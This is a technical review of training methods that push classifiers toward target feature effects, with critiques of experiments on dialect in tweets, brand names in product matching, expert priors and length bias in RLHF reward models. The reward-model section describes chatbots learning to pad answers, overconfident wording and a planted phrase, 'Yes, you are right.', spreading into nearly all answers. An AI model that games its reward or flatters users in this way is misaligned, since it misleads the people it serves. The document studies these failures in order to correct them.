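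The experiments instead used the squared penalty. With the same estimates, it would train the classifier to have a learned effect of 0.4 for the spurious feature. Having the estimates in the right order doesn't help, because the penalty compares each feature only with its own target. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AutoACER, as tested, recovers from wrong estimates. It also doesn't cover networks whose representation changes during training, or features mixed together in the representation, as dialect and sentiment probably are.

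The penalty in the theorem doesn't make the classifier match the features' effects, either. If two causal features had estimated effects of 0.5 and 0.2, the penalty per unit of weight would be 2 on the first and 5 on the second. With a strong enough penalty, the classifier of a given size that minimizes the training objective would use only the first feature and ignore the second, which also affects the label.

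### How the classifiers performed

Kumar and colleagues compared AutoACER with ordinary training and with Mouli and Ribeiro's method. That method trained the classifier on counterfactual inputs with unchanged labels so that it would ignore the features the method had classed as spurious. Kumar and colleagues measured average group accuracy and reliance on the spurious feature, which is the change in predicted probability when the feature is switched.

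On the synthetic texts with a hidden confounder, AutoACER had the best average group accuracy at every level of correlation, and its reliance on genre was close to zero. At correlations of 80% or higher, Mouli and Ribeiro's method failed to identify genre as spurious, so it was the same as ordinary training. On the digits, AutoACER relied much less on rotation, with similar accuracy.

On the tweets, AutoACER relied on race the least but was no more accurate than ordinary training. Mouli and Ribeiro's method had the best average group accuracy, despite relying on race more than ordinary training did. Its higher accuracy apparently came from more examples. The gain disappeared when the researchers halved the original data before adding the counterfactual inputs. The gain remained when they kept all the data but used only half of the enlarged set in each round of training, so extra training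 steps did not explain it. Combining the counterfactual inputs with AutoACER's penalty kept most of the accuracy gain and reduced the reliance on race.

The measure of reliance depends on the quality of the counterfactual tweets, which a version of GPT-3 wrote. Some look reasonable, such as "We don't want it to ever end" for "we don't wanna neva end". Others change more than dialect. In a tweet about a restaurant, GPT-3 added an exclamation mark and the hashtag "#CrackerBarrelCravings", which could make the tweet sound more positive. In another, it replaced "sit there" with "siddity there", although "siddity" means stuck-up. A classifier that reacts to such changes is not necessarily reacting to dialect. AutoACER also had an advantage on this measure, because its training penalty applied to pairs of this kind.

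### Why the wrong targets did so little harm

With a target of 0.3 for race, a tweet that had a 40% chance of being positive in one dialect should get a 70% chance in the other. The classifier would then label the same message negative or positive depending on its author's dialect. This would affect many tweets, since sentiment in this dataset is often about as likely to be positive as negative. Yet AutoACER had the lowest reliance on race even at the highest correlation.

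Kumar and colleagues then deliberately set wrong targets. On the synthetic texts, they trained the classifier with a target of 1 for genre, the largest possible effect, yet its reliance on genre stayed close to zero. They call this a form of self-correction and suggest their theorem as a possible reason. But the theorem is about the other penalty, and its condition on the order of the estimates was not met in these data. At 99% correlation, the Riesz estimate was 0.70 for genre and 0.29 for the fruit and flower words, which do affect the label. In the tweets, race was the only feature, so there was no other feature's estimate to compare.

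A penalty that worked as described could not have produced this result. With a strength of 10 and a target of 1, a classifier that ignores genre has a penalty of 10 × 1² = 10. One that gives a probability of 0.9 for one genre and 0.1 for the other has a penalty of only 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, plus an average prediction error of about 0.5. Training should therefore strongly favor the classifier that relies on genre.

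The published formula offers a likely explanation. It subtracts the output for the counterfactual input from the output for the original text and compares the result with τ. For a text that has the feature, this difference is the learned effect, δ. For a text without the feature, it is −δ, but the formula doesn't reverse the sign of the target. If a share p of the texts has the feature and δ is the same in all of them, the average penalty is:

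p(δ − τ)² + (1 − p)(−δ − τ)² = δ² − 2(2p − 1)τδ + τ²

This is smallest at δ = (2p − 1)τ. When half of the texts have the feature, as in the synthetic texts and roughly in the tweets, the minimum is at δ = 0 whatever the target is. An estimate of 0.37, or a deliberate target of 1, would therefore do no harm. But if the code follows the printed formula, AutoACER removed effects in these experiments instead of matching them, and it would also push a true effect of 0.29 towards zero.

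Results on CivilComments fit this explanation. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the race mentioned in a comment had an effect of 0.22 to 0.27 on toxicity labels at 99% correlation, which their rounding turns into a target of 0.3. Some of that effect could reflect annotator bias. All the methods they compared had a reliance on race of at most 0.10. A penalty that matched its target would have increased this reliance, but AutoACER reduced it almost to zero.

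If the code does reverse the sign where needed, the low reliance has no clear explanation. It may be partly due to how the researchers chose which version of a classifier to report. In the tests with deliberately wrong targets, they chose among versions from different stages of training using a score that rewarded low reliance. Either way, these experiments support using a target of zero when the true effect is zero. They don't show that a classifier can safely be trained to match a badly wrong estimate, because the classifiers didn't match the estimates they were given.

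## Brand names in product matching: targets taken from outside the labels

A target estimated from labels inherits their faults, such as annotators' bias or a reviewer's hidden opinion. A developer can instead take the target from a source that did not use the labels, such as a model trained earlier on other text or a subject expert.

### Why no word is misleading everywhere

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems* (Bansal, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used the first source a year before Bansal and Sharma published FEAG. Its network ranks products by their relevance to a given product, using only the products' titles. A pair was labeled relevant if Amazon recommended one product on the other's page.

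A brand name helps to match some pairs of products and can mislead the network on others. A shopper looking at a Samsung phone may want a case that fits Samsung phones, but probably doesn't want a Samsung refrigerator. If most Samsung products in the training data are phones, the network can learn to treat any two Samsung products as related, which fails once the shop adds refrigerators. The conditional effect of a brand therefore depends on both titles, so no list of brand names would be safe to delete.

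The network f turns each title into a vector of length 1. The relevance of item Z to title X is the dot product f(X)·f(Z), which is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. Bansal and colleagues started from a version of DistilBERT already trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and matching passages. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on the Amazon pairs. For a title X, a relevant item Z⁺ and an irrelevant item Z⁻, the loss is:

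max(0, 1 + f(X)·f(Z⁻) − f(X)·f(Z⁺))

This is zero only if the relevant item's score is at least 1 higher than the irrelevant item's.

Titles from five popular categories were left out of the training queries to test the network on unfamiliar products. On the familiar categories, fine-tuning raised precision at rank 1, the share of titles whose top recommendation is correct, from 20.0% to 38.7%. On the unseen categories, it lowered precision from 30.6% to 28.3%. On a larger set of products from the following year, precision rose from 25.7% to 26.0%, a negligible gain that the paper's abstract describes as a loss.

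Fine-tuning still causes such losses in newer systems. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a search tool for technical support that its developers fine-tuned on past support tickets. The paper reports that fine-tuning raised the share of relevant tickets in the top ten results from 66% to 85%, but lowered the equivalent figure for documents from 88% to 85%. The developers noticed the loss only after building a separate test for documents.

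### How "rowe" came to dominate a title

To see what the network had learned, Bansal and colleagues measured the importance of each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They masked one token at a time and checked how far the title's vector moved:

importance of token j = 1 − f(X)·f(X with token j masked)

In the title "Rowenta Z100 Non Toxic Soleplate Cleaner Kit", the pretrained network gave all tokens roughly equal importance. After fine-tuning, "rowe", a fragment of "Rowenta", far outweighed the rest, probably because Rowenta products are often relevant to each other. For "Rowe USA Spoke Wrench", a tool from an unrelated brand, the fine-tuned network's top five recommendations were all Rowenta products, including steam brushes and cleaning kits for irons. The pretrained network recommended four wrenches and a screwdriver.

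Importance differs from the learned effect in earlier sections because it doesn't show whether a token makes a particular item more or less relevant. A network can therefore have the right importance for a brand and still recommend the wrong products. Suppose a title's vector is (1, 0) and masking the brand changes it to (0.6, 0.8). The brand's importance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, but the brand raises the relevance of an item at (1, 0) from 0.6 to 1 and lowers that of an item at (0, 1) from 0.8 to 0.

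### Keeping importance close to the pretrained model's

Bansal and colleagues' main method, ITVReg, masks a random half of the tokens in each title X to create a shortened title X′. With f₀ as the pretrained network, it adds this penalty to the loss:

λ · (f(X)·f(X′) − f₀(X)·f₀(X′))²

This is also a squared difference between a learned quantity and a target, but here each title has its own target. ITVReg therefore doesn't apply one average effect to texts where a word's effect varies.

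They compared ITVReg with two simpler penalties. OutReg penalises any change in a title's vector, (f(X) − f₀(X))². MaskReg penalises (f(X)·f(X′) − 1)², so its target for the importance of the masked tokens is zero. Comparing ITVReg with MaskReg is therefore close to comparing matching a nonzero target with removing a feature's influence. However, both methods apply to random tokens, and MaskReg masked only 15% of tokens. The table shows precision at rank 1 in percent.

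| Method | Same year | Following year | Familiar categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 22.5 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.7 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 28.3 |
| MaskReg | 39.6 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 29.1 |
| ITVReg | 39.7 | 27.1 | 38.8 | 29.5 |
| OutReg | 38.0 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 31.2 |

ITVReg kept the whole gain on familiar products and did slightly better than MaskReg throughout, but on unseen categories it was worse than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. The cruder OutReg was the only method that beat the pretrained model there, and it lost 1 to 2 points on familiar products. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off for product photographs. A stronger penalty on changes to the vectors protected performance on unrelated images but reduced what the model learned about the products.

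Individual recommendations are mixed. For the Rowe wrench, ITVReg recommended five wrenches or wrench sets, while OutReg still recommended five Rowenta products. For a "Soleus Air Oscillating Reflective Heater", the model with ordinary fine-tuning recommended reflective tape and shoelaces. Bansal and colleagues present ITVReg's results for the heater as correct, but its first recommendation was a reflective band and only the fifth was a heater. They don't report the importance of brand names across the whole dataset, so it isn't clear that relying less on brands explains the better precision.

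They also tested the methods on finding duplicate questions in two technical forums, AskUbuntu and SuperUser. They trained on one forum and tested on the other, starting from either of two pretrained models. The scores measure how many duplicates a model finds while wrongly matching at most 5% of the other pairs, and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Weaker model, tested on SuperUser | Weaker model, tested on AskUbuntu | Stronger model, tested on SuperUser | Stronger model, tested on AskUbuntu |
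|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.5 | 31.8 | 80.7 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 | 59.3 |
| MaskReg | 77.6 | 33.8 | 79.0 | 32.1 |
| ITVReg | 78.9 | 47.0 | 82.9 | 60.1 |
| OutReg | 66.3 | 36.5 | 84.1 | 60.8 |

OutReg did as well as ITVReg or better with the stronger pretrained model, but much worse with the weaker one. ITVReg was at or near the top in every column. MaskReg came close to ITVReg on SuperUser but scored far below ordinary fine-tuning on AskUbuntu, which is fairly strong evidence against training every token's importance towards zero. On Quora, a general forum very different from SuperUser and AskUbuntu, every fine-tuning method made the stronger model worse.

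### The pretrained model can be wrong too

A pretrained model hasn't been trained on the labels for the new task, so it can't have learned their accidental correlations. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, tested this idea on Amazon reviews. They filtered the training data so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa was right on 53.3% of unfiltered reviews that contained one of these words. With a penalty on changes to the pretrained weights, it was right on 91.3%, compared with 95.6% when it was trained on unfiltered reviews.

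Neither word expresses an opinion, so their true effect on the label was close to zero, and the pretrained model was unlikely to treat either as praise or criticism. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address biases a model learns in pretraining.

Models for matching text have such biases. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them, including several trained on MS MARCO, like the model behind the Amazon experiments. For each of 250 questions, the models scored two documents. One contained the answer among unrelated sentences, and the other repeated the name in the question without answering it. The best model gave the document with the answer a higher score only 8% of the time. In other tests, the models gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did. A penalty that keeps a network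 close to such a model would help preserve these biases.

Reliance on brands can also vary greatly with the rest of the text. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial language models to choose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, only one of which had a real brand name. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a rating 0.075 stars higher, the models chose that brand about half the time. A target based on the identical products would therefore greatly overstate the brand's influence when the products differ. It is also unclear what the true effect should be, since a familiar brand can be a reasonable tiebreaker.

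### Asking an expert

The second outside source is expert knowledge. In CREDO, the method that Kancheti and colleagues developed, an expert describes how a feature t should affect the output by giving a prior function g(t). Training then matches the slope of the network's output to the slope of g:

minimise over f: average error + λ · average of max(0, |∂f/∂t − g′(t)| − ε)

The margin ε allows small deviations from the expert's slope. If the expert's slope is 0.10, the network's is 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 times λ. Because the penalty compares slopes, the expert doesn't need to know the absolute level of the output. For a word that is present or absent, the learned effect replaces the slope.

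The expert also has to say whether the prior describes a total or a direct effect. If owning a dog lowers a person's weight only because it leads to more walking, the total effect is negative, but the direct effect, with walking held fixed, is zero. The penalty above controls the direct effect because it holds all other inputs fixed. Controlling the total effect requires knowing which inputs the feature influences, and how.

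Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on numerical data instead of text. In one experiment, they used simulated data on Sangiovese grapes to predict whether the yield would be above average. In the simulation's equations, acidity lowers the yield, while potassium and polyphenols have no direct effect. The table shows the error in the learned direct effects.

| Feature | Ordinary training | CREDO |
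|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Polyphenols | 0.273 | 0.000 |
| Acidity | 0.600 | 0.064 |

On test data without added noise, accuracy was 82.95% with ordinary training and 82.60% with CREDO, so the network learned nearly the right effects with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the test inputs, CREDO was about 0.6 to 1.6 points more accurate. The priors came from the equations that had generated the data, so these results show how CREDO performs when the expert's priors are correct.

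### What happens if the expert is wrong

CREDO will also train a network to match a mistaken prior. On medical survey data, Kancheti and colleagues deliberately gave CREDO wrong slopes for the effect of race on health care use. Accuracy was 86.0% with a slope of zero, the value they considered correct, and 83.4% with a slope of 3. The 2.6-point drop might alert a developer who had both results, but 83.4% would not look suspicious by itself.

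Experts often know only the direction of an effect or the general shape of the curve. CREDO then tries a range of slopes and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. In a simulation with a true slope of 2, accuracy peaked at 87.6% with a slope of 2. But a slope of 1 reached 86.95%, almost the same as ordinary training, and 1.2 did better than 1.6. Accuracy was thus a weak guide to the size of the effect even though the network was given every variable that influenced both the feature and the outcome. With a hidden confounder, the slope that predicts best would include the confounder's influence.

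The closest equivalent for text is Liu and Avci's penalty, which pushes the influence of identity words to zero. On Wikipedia comments, the penalty raised F1 from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing the words with a placeholder lowered it to 0.607, perhaps because the placeholder also hid useful context. But the words have to be listed by hand, and Liu and Avci note that the classifier also ignores them when people use them as insults.

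Some researchers now use language models in place of experts to estimate feature effects. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) prompts a model, without showing it the data, for a best guess of each feature's effect and a standard deviation. A larger standard deviation lets the data override the guess more easily. The guesses may not come entirely from the model, though. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that the direction of the effects came partly from the researchers, while the model supplied the sizes.

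### Labels, models and experts compared

An effect estimated from labels is specific to the task and becomes more precise with more data, but estimating it requires overlap, unbiased labels and no hidden confounder.

Taking targets from a pretrained model requires neither overlap nor a list of suspicious words, which makes it practical for product titles that span thousands of brands. However, the targets measure how that model's output changes with a word, and the model may have been trained for a different purpose. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the model is most useful when it already performs well on the task and the new texts differ a lot from the training data. A developer can check this only with labelled examples from the new setting.

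An expert can overrule biased labels, as with identity words, but is less able to say how large an effect should be. Anyone can say that changing "3/10" to "8/10" shouldn't make a film review look more negative, but few people could say whether the effect should be 10 points or 50. If the developer chooses the size that gives the best accuracy on IMDB's labels, the reviewer's hidden opinion affects the target again.

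## Response length in reward models

A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. To train one, developers show annotators a prompt x with two answers and record which answer they choose. A network then learns to give each answer y a score r(x, y), called its reward. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the rewards:

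P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward model overvalues length, the chatbot learns to write too much. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a chatbot's answers became almost a third longer after RLHF with an ordinary reward model.

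Annotators tend to choose longer answers, and did so in 58% of the test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Lengthening an answer also changes its content, so the effect of length depends on whether the added words contain useful detail or only padding.

### Padding and useful detail

Suppose people add 0.6 to an answer's score for each useful fact and subtract 0.2 for every 100 words. Suppose also that answers contain, on average, one more useful fact for every 200 extra words. Adding 200 words of padding lowers the score by 0.4, so 40% of people prefer the padded version. An answer with 200 more words and one more useful fact scores 0.2 higher, and 55% prefer it.

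Both figures describe a true effect of length. The first is a direct effect, which holds the content fixed, and the second is a total effect, which lets the content grow as it usually does with length. Kancheti and colleagues ask their experts to distinguish between the two. The direct effect is especially important for RLHF because a chatbot can easily lengthen its answers by padding them.

The table compares these people with three hypothetical reward models. The last two columns show how often each would prefer the longer of two answers.

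| | Score per fact | Score per 100 words | 200 more words, no new fact | 200 more words, one new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | −0.2 | 40% | 55% |
| Model that uses only length | 0 | 0.1 | 55% | 55% |
| Model that ignores padding | 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 65% |
| Model with rewards uncorrelated with length | 0.6 | −0.3 | 35% | 50% |

The model that uses only length reproduces the raw association, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to pad its answers. The last model subtracts 0.3 per 100 words to cancel the 0.3 that the accompanying facts add on average. It therefore penalises padding more than people do, and it doesn't favour the longer answer even when that answer has an extra fact. Balancing a word against the label caused the same kind of error in the first section's numerical example.

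Experiments rarely separate padding from detail this neatly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features, including verbosity. In one of their examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The wordy version adds details that some readers would find useful, such as jogging, cycling, resistance training, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol.

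The effect also depends on the reader. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot answers rated by 1,396 people, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Length had a lower weight in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity in written feedback on that conversation or a previous one, and a higher weight for those who had asked for longer answers. These weights are associations, so they include the value of any detail in the longer answers. Using personal information improved the prediction of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, so using a single average effect might reduce accuracy only slightly. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few for a good estimate of one person's preferences.

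### Making rewards independent of length

Many correction methods try to make the reward independent of length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from counterfactual invariance, which here means that the reward should stay the same if only the length changes. They can't train for this directly because they lack pairs of answers that differ only in length. Instead, they sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins:

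minimise over r: average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + λ · Σ over pairs of bins: MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions using the smooth function whose average differs most between them, and is zero when the distributions are identical. The penalty is zero only if short, medium and long answers all have the same distribution of rewards.

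Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. It is necessary only if the parts of an answer that length doesn't affect are unrelated to length. If well-informed writers give both longer and better answers, a reward model that ignored padding completely would still give longer answers higher rewards on average, and it would be penalized for doing so.

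Wang and colleagues tested the method by training chatbots based on Llama-3 8B with different values of the penalty weight λ. These chatbots generally won more comparisons against the starting model than chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and a fixed length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to the same prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but the ranking alone can't show when the correction has gone far enough.

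A second version of their penalty compares lengths separately among chosen and among rejected answers, so it allows longer answers to have higher rewards if annotators chose them more often. It did better than the first version in a test where Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected one in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure fell to 62.6% with the first penalty and 19.8% with the second. The phrase clearly should have had no effect on the reward, but it is much less certain that this is true of length.

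Zhao and colleagues also aim to make rewards independent of length, but they first measure the shape of the bias. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small second network to predict its reward from the answer's length alone. The reward model then continues training on human choices, with a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, so the second can pick up any bias that remains. Before the correction, rewards rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so deducting a fixed amount per word would not have removed the bias at every length.

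The table shows how often the reward models agreed with annotators, in percent.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: all pairs | Qwen2.5-7B: longer answer chosen | Qwen2.5-7B: shorter answer chosen | Gemma2-9B: all pairs | Gemma2-9B: longer answer chosen | Gemma2-9B: shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

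Overall accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on the two kinds of pair became much more similar. Even a perfect reward model would probably be less accurate on pairs where annotators went against their usual preference, so this similarity is not by itself a sign of success, though Zhao and colleagues treat it as one.

The chatbot results are stronger evidence. When each reward model picked the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM's picks were shorter than the ordinary model's and beat the starting chatbot's answers more often (76.4% versus 73.8% of the time with Qwen, and 67.8% versus 65.8% with Gemma). GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so length is unlikely to explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues emphasise a larger gain in the "length-controlled" win rate, which statistically removes length's influence on the judge and so assumes that length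 should not count.

Zhao and colleagues write in their limitations section that it is an open question whether human preference is entirely independent of length. People often prefer thorough explanations, which tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for a long answer. If preference does depend on length, zero correlation between reward and length is the wrong target.

### Evidence of overcorrection

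Bu and colleagues tested two such corrections on WebGPT, a collection of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. The first balances the training data so that longer answers are preferred no more often than shorter ones. The second, ODIN, gives the reward model one output for quality and another for length, and discards the length output after training. The table shows the percentage agreement with annotators. ALBM is Bu and colleagues' own method.

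| Method | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 |
| Balancing | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 |

On pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer, balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they selected the pairs only by which answer won. An annotator may have chosen the longer answer because it was correct, regardless of its length. Some loss on these pairs is also unavoidable when a reward model stops using length as a shortcut.

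The drop of 3 to 4 points in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection. Based on the published figures, annotators chose the longer answer in roughly six of ten pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have been about as accurate as either corrected model. Chatbots trained with the corrected models also did badly on the length-sensitive questions when compared with a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model. The one trained with the balanced-data model won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%, and the one trained with ODIN won 26% and lost 40%. But GPT-4o judged the comparisons and may have favoured long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was among the features on which language-model judges differed most from people.

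In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, where correctness can be checked. For each problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. They aimed to remove differences in reward due to length when correctness is the same, not to make rewards independent of length in general.

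The table shows accuracy in percent before and after their correction.

| Reward model | Short correct solution: before | Wordy correct solution: before | Short correct solution: after | Wordy correct solution: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
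| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, preferred long solutions and otherwise could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The four newer models penalised wordiness, and AllenAI-Llama-8B was hardly better than chance when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to prevent a preference for long answers.

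A reader could reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, so a penalty for wordiness is not necessarily wrong. But the penalty is clearly too large if it makes an incorrect solution beat a correct one. The size of the problem is less certain, because a language model wrote the wordy versions and may have introduced mistakes when adding explanation.

The correction works on the network's internal representation h, from which the last layer computes the reward. Fein and colleagues average h over wordy correct solutions and over short correct ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every new representation:

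h′ = h − (p · h) p

This is a small-scale form of representation erasure. If the last layer is linear, the average difference in reward between the wordy and short solutions used to find p becomes zero, because the difference between their average representations lies entirely along p. Wordiness can still raise or lower the reward for individual solutions, and gaps of 5 to 6 points remained for the two Llama-based models.

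The method can correct errors in either direction. On a general benchmark, it lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B gave longer answers higher rewards on average but penalised wordy maths solutions. A method designed to make reward independent of length would have lowered the correlation and probably increased that penalty. Fein and colleagues report little loss of performance elsewhere. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

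Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also correct reward models without retraining them. Their method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated with length or one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. When the model scores an answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values. The features can then affect the reward only through other neurons.

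One experiment compared CIRM with two simpler methods that adjust the reward for length after the model has computed it. On RM-Bench, a benchmark with plain and elaborately styled answers, a method that estimates and subtracts the length bias raised one model's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the plain answer was better, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the styled answer was better. CIRM avoided this trade-off mainly because it changed the accuracies little, to 49.0% and 89.0%. On RewardBench, CIRM raised the same model's overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the two simpler methods raised it by 3.0 and 3.4 points.

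Chatbots trained on CIRM's choices had win rates up to 2.7 points higher than those trained on the original models' choices in three of four tests, and slightly lower in the fourth. Their answers stayed about the same length. Shinoda and colleagues show that small changes inside a reward model can help, but their results are weak evidence about what effect length should have.

### Other biases can grow when length is penalised

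A correction may bring the effect of length closer to its target and still make the chatbot worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama chatbot with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident in its wording and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, neither of which happened without the penalty.

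Lamparth and colleagues argue that training shifted towards another feature that the reward model overvalues. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, since leaving out qualifications and reasoning is an easy way to shorten an answer. The penalties were also extreme. On the Bradley–Terry scale, deducting 4 points for 100 extra tokens means that only 2% of people would prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The experiment doesn't show whether a realistic penalty would cause the same harm.

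Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the trained chatbot writes different answers from those in the test set, and a reward model can be accurate on the old answers but wrong about the new ones. They therefore recommend measuring how the chatbot's answers change in length, confidence and flattery, as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it worked.

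### Has anyone trained a reward model to match length's effect?

No published study appears to estimate the causal effect of length on human preference and then train a reward model to match it. Several studies include parts of this method.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the learned effect, which is how much a feature changes the reward itself. A language model rewrites an answer with the feature switched, then rewrites that version to switch the feature back. *RATE* compares the two rewrites because the model also makes unwanted changes, such as correcting typos. For example, a film review that started with a vowel and was full of typos had a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite no longer started with a vowel, but it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated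 effect of the first letter was zero. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have suggested a large effect.

The unwanted changes cancel out if they are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward independently of the feature. This is doubtful for length, since shortening removes details and lengthening adds them. However, a second rewrite can only replace lost details by inventing new ones, so the pairs probably compare a text with a wordier version of itself. If so, RATE's estimate for length should be closer to the effect of padding than of useful detail.

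Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of such comparisons. Their estimates cover only the reward models, so judging whether an effect is too large would also require a corresponding estimate for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected that kind of human evidence. They made pairs of answers with RATE's procedure and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They argue that a reward model should match people by preferring the altered answers about as often as they do. But they trained their models on pairs in which the altered answer always lost, whichever answer people would have chosen. Across the five features, this training reduced the average gap between the models' and people's rates of preferring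 altered answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. More of it could push a model below the human rate, since people sometimes prefer the altered answer.

ALBM, the method of Bu and colleagues, comes closest in training. It computes the reward as:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y)

The network learns the weight w(x) from human choices, so length can count more for some prompts than for others. But w(x) reflects the correlation between length and preference, including the value of any detail that the quality score misses, so it doesn't estimate the effect of length with the content held fixed. ALBM also didn't consistently improve accuracy. With Llama-3 8B as the base model, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training.

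A direct test of matching would combine these parts. Researchers could make short and wordy versions of the same answers and ask people which they prefer. If a share p of people prefers the wordy version, the target for the difference in reward is log(p / (1 − p)), or about −0.41 when p is 40%. The squared penalty that Bansal and Sharma describe would then become:

λ · (r(x, wordy) − r(x, short) − log(p / (1 − p)))²

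Adding the pairs to the training data, labelled with people's actual choices, would have a similar effect, because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals p. Unlike the IMDB star scores, these choices would be judgements of the finished text. Overlap would not be a problem, because both versions of every answer would exist.

Collecting human judgements would take the most work. With one judgement on each of 100 pairs, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Estimating p separately for ten kinds of prompt with the same precision would take 1,000 pairs, and more if the researchers also wanted to distinguish padding from useful detail.
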